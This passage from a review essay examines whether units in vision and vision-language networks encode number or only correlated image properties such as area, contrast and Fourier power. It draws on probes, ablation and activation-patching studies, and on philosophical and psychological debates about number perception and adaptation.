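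Randomly chosen units in the first three families already had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. The selected units did better, but this baseline makes a correlation of 0.6 much less impressive. Digits add another confound, because a model can treat them as a string of characters. The number 19 is close to 20 in value but closer to 91 as a string. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six language models to judge how similar pairs of numbers were, and found a tension between these two representations.

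A model's activity may also be similar across formats simply because it is about to output the same digit. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) addresses this by separating the part of the activity that determines the output digit from the rest. The remaining part still preserved numerical order and distances, in a form shared across input modalities and arithmetic operations, so shared output probably does not explain all of the agreement between formats. The paper also notes that matching patterns do not show that the model uses them in the same way.

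### Encoding or readout

A classifier may fail to transfer because the units no longer carry information about number (a failure of encoding), or because they carry it in a form the classifier has not learned to decode (a failure of readout).

Suppose a unit's response is log₂ n to n discs and log₂ n + 1 to n rings. A classifier trained on discs will treat a response of 3 as eight, so it will classify four rings as eight. It will get every set of rings wrong, even though the unit's response always increases with the number of rings. If a unit instead responded to white area, its response could increase with number in one type of display and decrease with number in another, and no single rule would then recover number from the response in both.

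Kajić and Nematzadeh examined a Swin network that was trained on displays with constant total area and performed poorly on circles of fixed size. In the layer just before its final classifier, images of fixed-size circles formed clusters in numerical order. They suggest that the classifier may not have used the dimensions that separated these clusters. However, total area is proportional to number when the circles have a fixed size, so the clusters could instead be ordered by area. The clusters show that the layer contained usable information about these displays, but not that it encoded number.

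In vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, recent evidence also points to the later stages. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, report that number is readable early in the part that processes the image. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models can compare quantities they cannot name.

An experimenter can separate the two causes by training a new classifier on the new images while leaving the network unchanged. If the old classifier fails and the new one succeeds, the information is present in a different form. When Brandes and colleagues changed the rule for object size, classifiers trained on the original images often misidentified objects, but classifiers trained on the new images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

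A new classifier trained on the new images can also use anything that varies with number in them, so these images need their own controls for area, spacing and contrast. A stricter test is to train one classifier on discs and rings together, then test it on a third kind of image, such as photographs of coins. If it succeeded, that would mean a single rule for reading the units works across all three.

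An experimenter can test a claim about one unit without a classifier, by finding the unit's preferred number with discs and then measuring its tuning curve again with rings or photographs. If the unit responds most strongly to four when shown discs but to two when shown rings, its response depends on the kind of object, even if a well-trained classifier could correct for the difference.

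## Whether the network uses the units: decoding, removal and circuit tracing

A unit's response may generalize to new objects and still play no part in what the network does. A layer can contain information about number that is hard to decode, and even when a simple classifier can decode it, the network may never use it.

The weakest of these claims is that a layer contains information about number. The pixels of a dot image determine the number of dots exactly, and each layer is computed from the one before, so later layers can't add information about number and can only put it into a simpler form. For example, a weighted sum of later activations might give the number of dots when they vary in size, which no weighted sum of pixels can do.

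Researchers test for this simpler form with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read something from a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. The linear classifiers that Cho and colleagues trained to compare dot arrays were probes. A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit's response is log₂ n, where n is the number of dots, and another's is log₂ A, where A is their total area. If the network's output depends only on the second unit, a probe can still read the number of dots perfectly from the first, but setting the first unit to zero doesn't change the output.

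To find out whether a network uses a unit, an experimenter therefore has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes. The simplest such change is ablation, which sets the activation to zero.

### Matching images by number

Nasr and colleagues tested whether their 3,601 selected units could support judgments of number. They added a small network that took the units' responses to two images as input. It had 16 intermediate units and two outputs, "same number" and "different number". They trained it on labelled pairs without changing the object-recognition network. The added network classified 81% of new pairs correctly.

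The first image in each pair showed 1 to 30 dots, and the second showed 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many. If all five ratios were equally common, only a fifth of the pairs would match, and always answering "different" would be right 80% of the time. Nasr and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which implies that half of the pairs matched, but they do not state the proportion in their method. Still, the answers did depend on number. "Same" was most common when the two numbers were equal and became less common as they moved apart, and larger numbers were confused over a wider range, as Weber's law predicts.

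The added network learned from labelled pairs, so its success shows that information about number was available in the selected units, but not that the object-recognition network used it. The object-recognition network next averages each feature map over its 49 positions and classifies objects from the 768 averages. Silencing the selected units and checking which photographs the network then misclassifies would test what it uses them for.

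The 81% also needs to be compared with the result for units that failed the selection rule. In Chapalain, Thirion and Eger's study of trained networks, number was easier to decode when the selected units were left out, so the unselected units might do as well or better here.

When the added network judged wrongly, the selected units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials (p = 0.019). Nasr and colleagues compare this with the drop in monkey neurons' responses, but the network result is less informative. The selected units were the added network's only input, so an error had to come from their responses or from the weights the added network had learned for them. In a monkey, many neurons outside the recorded sample could have caused the error, so the recorded neurons' responses need not have dropped.

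Nasr and colleagues also silenced the monotonic units in the last three layers, and accuracy fell to 77%. They conclude that matching did not depend on these units. But the added network could still have relied on monotonic responses that their straight-line criterion missed, or on the about 1,050 units preferring one or thirty that remained among its inputs.

### Units that prefer an empty image

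Nasr and Nieder silenced units according to the number each unit preferred. A fifth of their selected units preferred the empty image, and these units also responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three. They take this as a sign that the network places zero next to one on an ordered number line, as monkeys and crows seem to do.

An empty image, however, has no dot area, edges or contrast. A unit whose response falls as contrast rises would therefore respond most to the empty image, then to one dot, then to two. No control set can prevent this, because an empty image cannot have the same dot area as an image with dots. The order of the responses is thus weak evidence that the units encode the absence of dots as a number.

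To test matching, Nasr and Nieder trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between categories, on 600 pairs of images and tested it on 600 new pairs. They repeated the procedure 50 times with newly generated images.

| Test images | Accuracy, all trials | Accuracy, trials with zero |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | 80% | 96.6% |
| Equal area and pair distance | 79.3% | 98.9% |
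| Varied shapes, equal hull | 80.3% | 93% |

When the classifier was wrong about zero, it confused it with one more often than with two.

Nasr and Nieder conclude that the classifier did not rely on low-level features, because its accuracy was similar in the two control sets. However, both images in each test pair came from the same set, and images that share a display rule and a number tend to share other magnitudes. In the equal-area set, for example, two images with three dots have nearly the same total perimeter, so a classifier could do well by matching perimeters. A harder test would pair images from different sets.

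For the removal experiment, the researchers trained another classifier to identify the number of dots in an image, from zero to four. It was right on 84.6% of new images, compared with 20% for guessing. They then silenced all the zero-preferring units by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the classifier, and it became significantly worse at recognising the empty image. Silencing an equal number of randomly chosen units with other preferences impaired recognition of one to four dots but not of the empty image. Silencing all the units that preferred a particular number from one to four impaired recognition of that number.

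This deficit is specific, which shows that the classifier relied on different units for different numbers. But almost any sensible rule for reading the number from tuned units will produce such a pattern. Suppose there are only two units, the first responding most to zero and the second to one, and the classifier outputs zero when the first responds more and one when the second does.

| Image | Zero unit | One unit | Answer | Answer with zero unit silenced | Answer with one unit silenced |
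|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 0.2 | Zero | One | Zero |
| One dot | 0.4 | 1.0 | One | One | Zero |

Silencing either unit causes an error only for the number it responds to most strongly. The same would happen if both units responded to contrast instead of number, and if the object-recognition network didn't use either of them.

Retraining the classifier after the removal would make the test more informative. If the new classifier recognised the empty image just as well, other units must also carry the information. That seems likely, because a low response in units that prefer dots also indicates that the image has no dots.

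### What survives number training

These experiments are limited partly because they use an added classifier. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023), Mistry, Strock and colleagues instead trained the whole network to name numbers, so removing units can change the network's own answers.

The network has four layers, with feedback connections, named after the brain areas V1, V2, V3 and IPS (the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe with many number-tuned neurons). Mistry and colleagues started with weights trained on photographs of objects, then trained the network on 36,000 images of one to nine dots. The images came in eight conditions, which combined different rules for dot size, total area and convex hull so that no single property was consistently correlated with number.

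Accuracy on new images was 13.1% before number training, close to the 11% expected from guessing, and rose to 77% after one pass through the training images and 99.6% after fifty. The starting accuracy is weak evidence about the object-trained layers, because the output layer for the nine numbers was presumably new and untrained. Training only that output layer would have shown how much information about number could already be read from the layers before it.

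Before number training, about 6% of the units in the top layer, IPS, were number-selective. After training, 2.9% of these units had the same preferred number, 17% were selective for a different number, and 80% no longer met the selection rule. Among the units that remained selective, about one in seven kept its preference, compared with the one in nine expected if training had assigned the nine numbers at random. The original preferences therefore seem to have had little influence on the final ones.

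Mistry and colleagues then cut the connections from the persistent units to the output, and accuracy remained at 99.7%. When they instead kept only these units and cut all the others, accuracy fell to 25%. They conclude that number units that arise from object recognition are not an essential foundation for learning about number.

The removal result supports a narrower conclusion. The persistent units made up only 0.2% of the top layer, or about fifty of some 25,000, and a large network would probably work about as well without any fifty units. Other units may also carry the same information and compensate for the loss. The 25% is hard to interpret too, because the output weights were learned with the whole layer present. Removing random groups of fifty units, and separately keeping only such groups, would provide baselines for both figures. To test whether the original number units are a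 foundation for learning, an experimenter could remove all of them before number training and see whether the network learned more slowly.

After training, 86% of top-layer units responded to both number and stimulus condition. The selection rule would exclude these units, yet the network identified numbers almost perfectly. Some of them may have responded almost identically across conditions, but the network can also use units whose responses vary, because the output can combine them so that the effects of dot size cancel.

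A unit can also rank the numbers in the same order across conditions while its overall response level changes. Mistry and colleagues measured how well each unit's ranking of the nine numbers agreed across the eight conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Among selective units in the top layer, average agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.91 with training, and they report the same trend when units that also responded to condition are included. During the first ten passes, accuracy correlated with the share of number-sensitive units whose preference was new (0.80), but only when they counted units that also responded to condition. This correlation is suggestive at most, because it rests on ten measurements from one training run.

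These results undermine the assumption that only purely selective units matter, but the experiment did not directly compare the importance of pure and mixed units. That would require removing equal numbers of each from the trained network.

### When the answer is worse than the probe

Vision-language models make it easier to compare what a probe can read with what a model does. A vision encoder turns an image into a series of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each start out describing one small patch of the image. A language model then processes these tokens together with a question and writes an answer.

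Fu and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2021 and 2025 on 10,800 images of apples, butterflies and human figures. Each image showed one of twelve numbers of objects, from 1 to 100, and the models chose their answers from a list. Of the six conditions, the baseline gave all items the same area, a second fixed total area instead, and a third fixed the perimeter of the convex hull. The other three successively removed texture, shape and colour from the baseline images, leaving silhouettes, then coloured dots, then grey dots.

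Accuracy ranged from 15.56% for the weakest model to 83.97% for the strongest, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. In an analysis of variance, accuracy depended far more on the model than on the condition. The four best models averaged 95% for one to four objects but 52% for 20 to 100.

Fu and colleagues then trained probes on the activations of each layer. Number became readable early in the vision encoder in both strong and weak models. In the later layers of the language model, it remained readable in the strong models but quickly became less readable in the weak ones. The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in how the language model turns the information into an answer, but acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

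The early readability may have a simple cause. Fu and colleagues trained the probes only on the coloured dots, which all had the same area, and used the average of all the patch tokens as input. Suppose an image has N patches and each of its n dots fills k of them. If b is the token for an empty patch and d the token for a patch inside a dot, then

average token = b + (kn / N)(d − b).

The average therefore moves along a straight line in proportion to kn, the total area. A linear probe could decode number from it even if the encoder only distinguished coloured patches from white ones.

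Dots with a constant total area would test this. In Fu and colleagues' constant-area condition, the items together cover 250,000 pixels, the same as 100 items in the baseline. A probe that had learned from the baseline dots to infer number from area would output 100 for every such image. Fixing total area raised the strong models' accuracy slightly, from 77.8% to 79.1%, and the weak models' from 20.2% to 32.2%. The models' written answers therefore did not depend on area in this way, and the area explanation applies only to the probes.

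*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, by Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), reports an even larger gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own. They trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards and up to 99 characters in text. The model counted stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy dropped to zero from 50 onwards. A probe trained on the same range still gave the right count up to 120.

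However, this probe only classified whether each of the 361 board positions held a black stone, and the researchers added up the results outside the network. Its success shows that the encoder registers each stone. The model could also classify whether the number of stones in an image, from 50 to 99, matched the number of characters in a text, with more than 70% accuracy over most of that range. This is better evidence that the model had information about the total.

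Pang and colleagues also masked the tokens of one to five black stones, and the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. This shows that the model uses those tokens to produce its count. The number of white stones varied separately, so the model could not rely on the total area of all stones. But every stone was the same size, so masking black stones reduced the black area in proportion to their number, and the result doesn't show which of the two the model was using.

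### Copying activations between images

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value for a different image, instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on a source image and stores its activations, then runs it on a target image and overwrites chosen activations at one layer with the stored ones. The later layers compute the answer from the altered activations. If the answer moves from the correct one for the target towards the correct one for the source, the copied activations influence the answer.

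Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both patching and probes on a vision transformer, a network that exchanges information between patch tokens at every layer. They fine-tuned it to count one to ten black shapes. It produces its answer from a separate summary token. They compared its runs on 20 pairs of images, with certain shapes present in one image and absent from the other.

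| Activations | Can a probe read the total? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape tokens, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Shape tokens, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying a shape's token from an image of two shapes into an image of one changed the answer from one to two, even when the same shape was present in both images. The token must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the image. That information was imprecise, because copying one shape's token from an image of three shapes into an image of one raised the answer to two but never to three. In the final layers, the total was easy to read from every shape's token, but the summary token no longer took in information from those tokens.

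This is the clearest case of the difference between readable and used information, because the results of the two tests disagree in both directions within one network. Someone relying on a probe would have focused on the final shape tokens, which had no effect, and overlooked the middle ones, which did have an effect.

Che, Xue and colleagues (*Counting Circuits*, 2026) applied patching to much larger models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 layers. They used 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of black dots. For each layer and group of tokens, they measured how often copying the activations from one image to the other changed the model's answer to the number for the source image.

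The image tokens determined the answer up to about layer 15. Their influence then dropped sharply, while the influence of the prompt's last token rose and peaked at layer 23. Copying the question tokens had almost no effect. The information that determines the count therefore moves from the image tokens to the last token, where the model begins its answer. The correct number word became the model's top choice only in layers 27 and 28. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a common two-stage pattern in several models fine-tuned to count. When the models learned to count directly, the transition was more gradual and depended on the number of objects, which suggests that larger counts may need more layers.

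Che and colleagues then patched individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They scored each head's importance by the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct answer, and 43 of the 784 heads scored above 0.05. They also translated each head's output into the words it most favoured.

| Head | Importance score | Share of attention on the image | Correct number is the top word |
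|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 0% |

The two earlier heads strongly affect the answer, but their output rarely or never translates into the correct number. They may carry the number of dots in a form that the translation cannot decode, or something else that affects the count, such as the dots' area or positions.

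The important heads are not devoted to counting either. In another test, Che and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its average over a set of images, which removes information about the particular image but keeps the activation at a typical level. They identified the twenty most important heads for each of several tasks. Counting shared about ten of its twenty heads with tasks that require more reasoning, an overlap of more than a third of the combined set.

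The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,000 simple images of dots and polygons to see whether these findings could improve its counting. They also trained some layers to direct attention to the objects, and sharpened the attention of the important heads. The table shows accuracy on generated photographs and on PixMo-Count, a set of real-world images.

| Version of the model | Generated photographs | PixMo-Count |
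|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| With attention directed to objects | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| With sharpened heads as well | 84.8% | 64.2% |

More than half of each gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, which needs no knowledge of the circuit. The generated photograph set has only 180 images, so the other two steps together added about nine correct answers there. The improvement is compatible with the proposed account of how the model counts, but supports it less directly than the patching does.

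Che and colleagues criticise earlier work on counting for relying on probes. They argue that, with simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. The averaging calculation above shows how that could happen. For their own probe, they averaged only the tokens that lay on objects. Such an average does not automatically grow with the number of objects. This probe's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23, where the patching had located the transfer.

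But their patching has the same weakness as many probes. All their dots had a radius of 4 pixels, so going from three dots to five also increased the black area by two thirds. The experiment traces the path of the information that made the answers differ, but it can't distinguish number from total area anywhere along that path.

### A patching test of number against total area

The remedy is to choose source images that differ from the target in number or in total area, but not both. Suppose the target image shows four dots of 400 pixels each. The table lists four source images and gives each one's total perimeter and aggregate Fourier power relative to the target.

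| Source image | Dots | Area of each | Total area | Total perimeter | Fourier power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pair | 8 | 400 | 3,200 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| More dots | 8 | 200 | 1,600 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Larger dots | 4 | 800 | 3,200 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Higher contrast | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | × 1 | × 1.4 |

The experimenter copies the activations of a group of units or heads from each source image into the run on the target, then measures how far the model's preference shifts from "four" towards "eight". If the group carries number, the shift should occur with the usual pair and with more dots, but not with larger dots or higher contrast. If it carries total area, larger dots should cause the shift and more dots should not. If it carries total perimeter, more dots and larger dots should cause the same shift. If it carries Fourier power, more dots and higher contrast should each cause a shift.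 The usual pair cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Eight dots are also twice as dense as four in the same field, so the experimenter also needs a source image with four dots in half the field area. Copying from a second image of four dots, with the same sizes but new positions, shows how much the answer changes when number and all of these magnitudes stay the same.

The experimenter should copy only part of a layer. Replacing all the image tokens at an early layer would in effect give the model the source image. A model that counts correctly would then answer "eight" when the source has more dots and "four" when it has larger dots, so the layer would appear to encode number even if its activations only rearranged the pixels. The experimenter should also use only images that the model counts correctly without patching. Otherwise, a shift in the model's answer might reflect its usual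 mistakes with large or faint dots.

A further check is to copy activations in the other direction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests both directions on images that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. It copies activations between a run that gives the visible colour and a run that gives the usual one, and measures how often the answer flips. In the dot test, copying activations from the four-dot image into the eight-dot run should lower the answer towards four. If copying works only in the first direction, other components may be able to keep the answer at eight without the patched ones.

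The layer at which a group passes the test also matters. A head near the end of the network may pass only because it carries the word "eight" after the model has already worked out the answer. A group is a better candidate for a visual code for number if it passes before the number word becomes readable, which happens at about layer 19 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same test could be applied to the selected units of an image-recognition network that has an output for number, such as the network of Mistry and colleagues.

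## Do the controls establish a concept of number or only a correlate?

Most claims that a unit encodes number depend on an argument by elimination:

1. The unit's response changes with the number of items.
2. When number stays the same, the response does not change with total area, density or any other property that the experimenter varied.
3. Therefore, the unit encodes number.

We can conclude that a unit encodes number only if the experimenter controlled for every other property that could have produced its response. No experiment can guarantee this, because many properties of an image rise or fall with number, and researchers can control only for the ones they have thought of. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder controlled for the usual ones in 2019, three years before Paul and colleagues showed that aggregate Fourier power also follows number.

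The same objection arises for human perception. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck (2021) distinguish two versions of it. The strong version is that nobody could ever tell whether people represent number or only the magnitudes that vary with it. The weak version is that it is possible to tell, but so difficult that the current evidence does not favour number.

Clarke and Beck reject the strong version because it would rule out most of psychology. Researchers also credit infants with representing causes and agents, although no experiment can present a cause without other visible properties, so they choose the hypothesis that best explains many different experiments. For human number perception, these include tests in which newborns matched the number of tones to the number of objects, and tests in which preschoolers compared dots with tones about as well as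 they compared dots with dots. The evidence for most number units comes from a few kinds of dot image, so the same reasoning supports claims about those units much less strongly.

The weak version also allows for an observer who switches between magnitudes, using dot size when total area is constant and total area when dot size is constant, so no single magnitude has to predict number across an experiment. Clarke and Beck call this ad hoc unless someone can state a rule for switching that works across many experiments. Their reply is less convincing for networks, because training can produce any combination of cues that reduces error, however hard it is to describe. But a proposed combination is easier to test in a network, because the experimenter can calculate it for thousands of images and compare it with the unit's responses.

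### Five positions

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder hold that their units encode abstract number. Their best argument is that the units resemble number neurons in monkeys. The same rule selects both, their tuning curves widen in the same way, and the units' responses also support judgments of whether two numbers match. Anyone who accepts this evidence for neurons seems bound to accept it for units. The argument is weaker, however, because the evidence for neurons also includes responses to sounds and a link to the animal's own mistakes.

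For Zhang and Wu, a network has an abstract concept of number if it can tell how many objects there are even when their shape, size and density differ from those in the training images. Their number-trained network lost a third of its accuracy when object sizes varied more. A network with this concept should not do that, because the number of objects does not depend on their size.

Their result rules out less than they infer. An answer counted as correct only if it picked the exact number from sixteen options. The answers for each number formed a single peak, so the errors were not scattered at random. People who glance at 28 dots would often be wrong by two or more as well. The network therefore could not recognize exact numbers independently of size, but it may still have had an approximate sense of number.

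Leibovich and colleagues (2017) and Gebuis and colleagues (2016) argue that people build judgments of number from continuous magnitudes. These magnitudes are always present and affect judgments even when irrelevant. In an example quoted by Clarke and Beck, who disagree with this view, Gebuis and colleagues argue that it would make little sense for the brain to work out exactly which queue at passport control has fewer people and then change its answer because of how tall they are. The view also offers an explanation for why non-numerical cues influence young children more than adults, a difference noted by Testolin and colleagues. Children could gradually learn to ignore irrelevant magnitudes.

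Clarke and Beck reply that the same argument would also show that people do not perceive duration or area. Size and brightness affect judgments of duration, and number affects judgments of area and density at least as much as they affect judgments of number. The influence may arise when two magnitudes compete to determine a response, or because people sensibly use a correlated cue to improve an imprecise estimate. By the same reasoning, a small effect of dot size does not show that a unit fails to encode number.

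Burr, Anobile and colleagues treat number as a primary perceptual attribute, one that people perceive directly, as they do colour or motion. One argument is that people judge number more precisely than area or density (Cicchini et al., 2016). If the brain calculated number from separate, imprecise estimates of area and density, its estimates of number should normally be less precise than either. Yousif and Keil (2020) replied that the advantage disappears when researchers measure perceived rather than geometric area, but they accept that perceived area cannot fully explain estimates of number.

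Testolin and Zorzi take the middle position that number and other magnitudes both shape the response. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) describes number as a high-order statistic of an image, which a network can learn because number accounts for much of the variation among pictures of objects. Their model adds up the responses of many small filters and adjusts the sum using a signal for total area. Its Weber fraction, which is lower when discrimination is more precise, was about 0.35 before the number layer was trained and 0.20 afterward. In their 2020 study with Dolfi and Rochus, they conclude that number can emerge as a "partially disentangled factor" without a system dedicated to it.

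This position best fits the measured influences of number, size and spacing, partly because it is the most modest. It describes what affects a response but leaves open what the response represents. The model also shows that two of the other positions conflict less than they seem to. It uses total area to compute its output, as Leibovich and colleagues would expect, but the adjustment makes the output follow number more closely.

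### Mechanism and content

Any visual system has to compute number from patterns of light, so finding that a response depends on filters, area or Fourier power does not show that it represents those things instead of number.

Clarke and Beck argue, by analogy with depth perception, that a system could estimate number from area and density and still represent number. The visual system works out how far away an object is from cues such as the difference between the two eyes' images and the way objects shift as the viewer moves, yet people perceive depth and not just the cues. The system may depend mainly on different cues on different occasions, but the single hypothesis that it represents depth explains people's judgments each time.

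The reply works only if the response follows number when number and the cue no longer vary together. Suppose one unit measures aggregate Fourier power, and another divides that power by the average contrast of the items. Paul and colleagues suggest the visual system could make this correction. The table uses their approximate formula, in which power grows as n^0.47.

| Image | Fourier power | Fourier power divided by contrast |
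|---|---|---|
| 4 dots, full contrast | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 dots, full contrast | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 16 dots, half contrast | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Both units use Fourier power. The first responds almost equally to four clear dots and sixteen faint ones, so the claim that it represents number fails even given the reply. The second still distinguishes four from sixteen, so it is a better candidate. But it would respond equally to dots joined by bars and dots with broken bars, which have the same Fourier power and contrast. People see fewer items when the bars join the dots. An experimenter who used only separate, full-contrast dots could not tell either unit from one that counted.

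A unit whose response doesn't match number, for example because it responds too weakly to faint dots, may still represent number, but sometimes inaccurately. Similarly, a stereoscopic picture looks deep although it is flat, and nobody concludes from this that vision represents only the difference between the two eyes' images. But calling the unit's response an error requires some standard for what the unit is supposed to track.

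Animals have a standard for when a response gets number wrong if their sense of number evolved because it helped them find food or avoid danger. Training labels provide such a standard for a network trained to name numbers. A network trained only to recognise objects was never trained to get numbers right, so its weak response to faint dots could just as well be a correct measure of contrast as a wrong measure of number. Clarke and Beck acknowledge that they have no general theory of what makes a response represent one thing and not another. They suggest preferring properties that science already recognises, but this does not help here, since number and Fourier power both qualify.

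The depth analogy suggests a useful test. The case for depth is strong because different cues lead to the same judgment. There is no such case for number if a unit always depends on one image statistic. But if a unit responded the same way to four solid dots, four thin outlines and four photographed cups, where the useful cues differ, number would explain its response better than any one of those cues.

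### Sensitivity, representation and concept

Part of the disagreement comes from using "encodes number" to mean three different things. A system is sensitive to number if changing the number changes its response, whatever the mechanism. It represents number if its response stands for number. Having a concept of number requires more, such as the ability to apply the concept to anything countable and to reason with it.

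Clarke and Beck use an experiment by Plotnik and colleagues (2019) to illustrate how an animal can be sensitive to number without representing it. Elephants smelled two covered buckets of sunflower seeds and tended to choose the one with more seeds, with a precision that followed Weber's law. But more seeds presumably smell stronger, so the elephants may have represented only the strength of the smell, even though the number of seeds affected their choices.

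Clarke and Beck distinguish number from magnitudes such as weight by pointing out that number depends on what counts as one item. If a closet contains six pairs of shoes, the number of things in it is six or twelve, depending on whether we count pairs or shoes, but their total weight is the same either way. Philosophers call this dependence the second-order character of number. Human number perception seems to share it, because people perceive fewer dots when bars join them, an effect called the connectedness illusion.

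*The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021), one of the published commentaries, disputes this step, calling the empirical claim behind it dubious and arguing that perceiving a multitude of objects would explain as much as perceiving a number. Joining dots also changes which objects a person sees, so the illusion might not distinguish the two accounts. Either reading would still be an important result for a network unit, because the response of a unit that only summed contrast would not depend on how the image divides into objects.

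A unit in an ordinary image-recognition network can only partly meet this standard. Its response depends only on the image, so it cannot indicate twelve for shoes and six for pairs in the same picture. Different units could respond to the two numbers, but choosing between them requires information about what to count. A vision-language model receives that information in the question, so its later activations could differ between "How many shoes?" and "How many pairs?"

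Some researchers reserve the term "number" for precise concepts. As Clarke and Beck report, Rafael Núñez argues that a basic grasp of eight requires treating it as categorically different from seven, which the approximate sense of number does not do. Susan Carey argues that this sense treats five and six as more alike than four and five, and so obscures the fact that each whole number is one more than the last.

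Clarke and Beck respond that a representation can be imprecise even if the thing it represents is precise. A person's weight is an exact quantity, but someone can represent it as roughly that of a professional footballer. Representing something also doesn't require knowing everything essential about it, since people thought about water long before they knew its chemical composition. On their view, the approximate sense and the word "eight" can represent the same number in different ways, just as analog and digital clocks both represent the time. They accept that the approximate sense represents numbers without concepts.

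*Sizes, ratios, approximations* (2021) questions whether what a system represents is as independent of how it does so as Clarke and Beck assume. If not, a unit broadly tuned around eight may represent something other than what the word "eight" represents, such as a range of numbers.

Clarke and Beck also argue that the approximate number sense represents fractions. Hubbard and Matthews (2021) argue in *Ratio-based Perceptual Foundations for Rational Numbers, and Perhaps Whole Numbers, too?* that the evidence favours a separate system for ratios. Their distinction also applies to networks, where a unit's selectivity for the proportion of white dots is not necessarily evidence of how the network encodes the number of dots.

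These distinctions reduce the conflict over network units. Zhang and Wu require exact recognition under new conditions, which is close to requiring a concept of number. Nasr and colleagues need only show that a response represents number approximately. A network could therefore fail Zhang and Wu's test and still contain units that represent number. But selecting units statistically shows only that they are sensitive to number under limited controls, not that they represent it.

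### The dispute over number adaptation

Number adaptation in human perception is a familiar sign of number coding, but a possible rival explanation has recently emerged. Burr and Ross reported in 2008 that after thirty seconds of looking at 400 dots, people saw 100 dots as about 30, and that looking at a small number made a later group seem more numerous. More than thirty studies have since supported the effect, and researchers often cite it as evidence that people see number directly.

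Researchers had tested the main rival explanation, that people adapt to density. To separate number from density, DeSimone and colleagues (2020) varied the area the dots occupied, and they still found adaptation. Fornaciai and colleagues (2016) used joined dots. After people had looked at 20 separate dots, 20 dots joined in pairs seemed less numerous than usual, but 20 separate dots did not. We would expect this if people adapt to the number of objects they perceive.

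In *Number adaptation*, Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) nevertheless proposed another explanation, the "old news" hypothesis. The visual system tends to filter out things that stay the same. If a dot in the test display appears where there was a dot before, the system may treat it as the same dot and suppress it. A display of 200 dots covers more positions than one of ten, so more of the test dots would be suppressed after it. People would then see fewer dots without having adapted to number.

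Overlap between displays is a confound like total area, because it rises with the number of dots in the first display. As far as Yousif and colleagues could tell, earlier studies had always placed dots at random and so had not controlled for overlap. They compared test displays in which every dot overlapped an earlier dot with displays in which none did. Observers chose the display without overlap as more numerous 59% of the time. With a 0.4-second pause between displays, there was no effect across all trials combined, but a weaker effect remained in the planned comparison.

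The hypothesis also explains a puzzling result by Grasso and colleagues (2022), who found that adaptation disappeared when the dots changed from blue to green. If adaptation to number can cross from sounds to sights, a change of colour should not stop it. But if the visual system filters out old dots, changing their colour could make them register as new.

Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) reply in *Number adaptation* that the effect of overlap is far too small. They measured it in just-noticeable differences, one of which leads people to choose the more numerous display 75% of the time. A preference of 59% corresponds to only about a third of a just-noticeable difference. In their own experiment, people looked at 100 dots for five seconds and then judged displays of about 50. Perceived number fell by about 35%, or more than two just-noticeable differences, whether all, none or a random share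 of the dots overlapped.

This is strong evidence against exact overlap as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis, because Yousif and colleagues suggest that the visual system may also treat a nearby dot as an old one that has moved. That flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to test.

Adaptation to small numbers distinguishes the explanations better, because filtering out old dots, as the old news hypothesis proposes, can only lower perceived number. Burr and colleagues found that after people looked at six dots, a group of twelve seemed 16% more numerous on average. Yousif and colleagues doubt that such increases occur. Burr and colleagues suggest that their critics' displays of 100 dots were so dense that people saw them as texture. If the increase is reliable for sparse displays, the old news hypothesis cannot be the whole explanation.

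Burr and colleagues also cite an experiment on people's confidence in their answers, which is lowest when two displays look equally numerous. After adaptation, the point of least confidence moved to where the displays looked equal. When the experimenters shifted people's answers by changing the rewards, confidence did not move in the same way. Adaptation therefore seems to change perception, not just the choice of answer. With dots, this result fits both explanations, because the old news hypothesis also holds that people see fewer of them. But the same pattern appeared after people tapped their hands, which is harder to explain with that hypothesis because tapping leaves no old dots to filter out.

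In a second reply, *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025), Frank Durgin sides with the critics on the main question. But he argues that their account, which is based on specific dots, may not be abstract enough, because adaptation builds up over time. He also reports an experiment that confirmed the critics' predictions about neutral adaptation. The critics answered both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*, so the dispute remains open.

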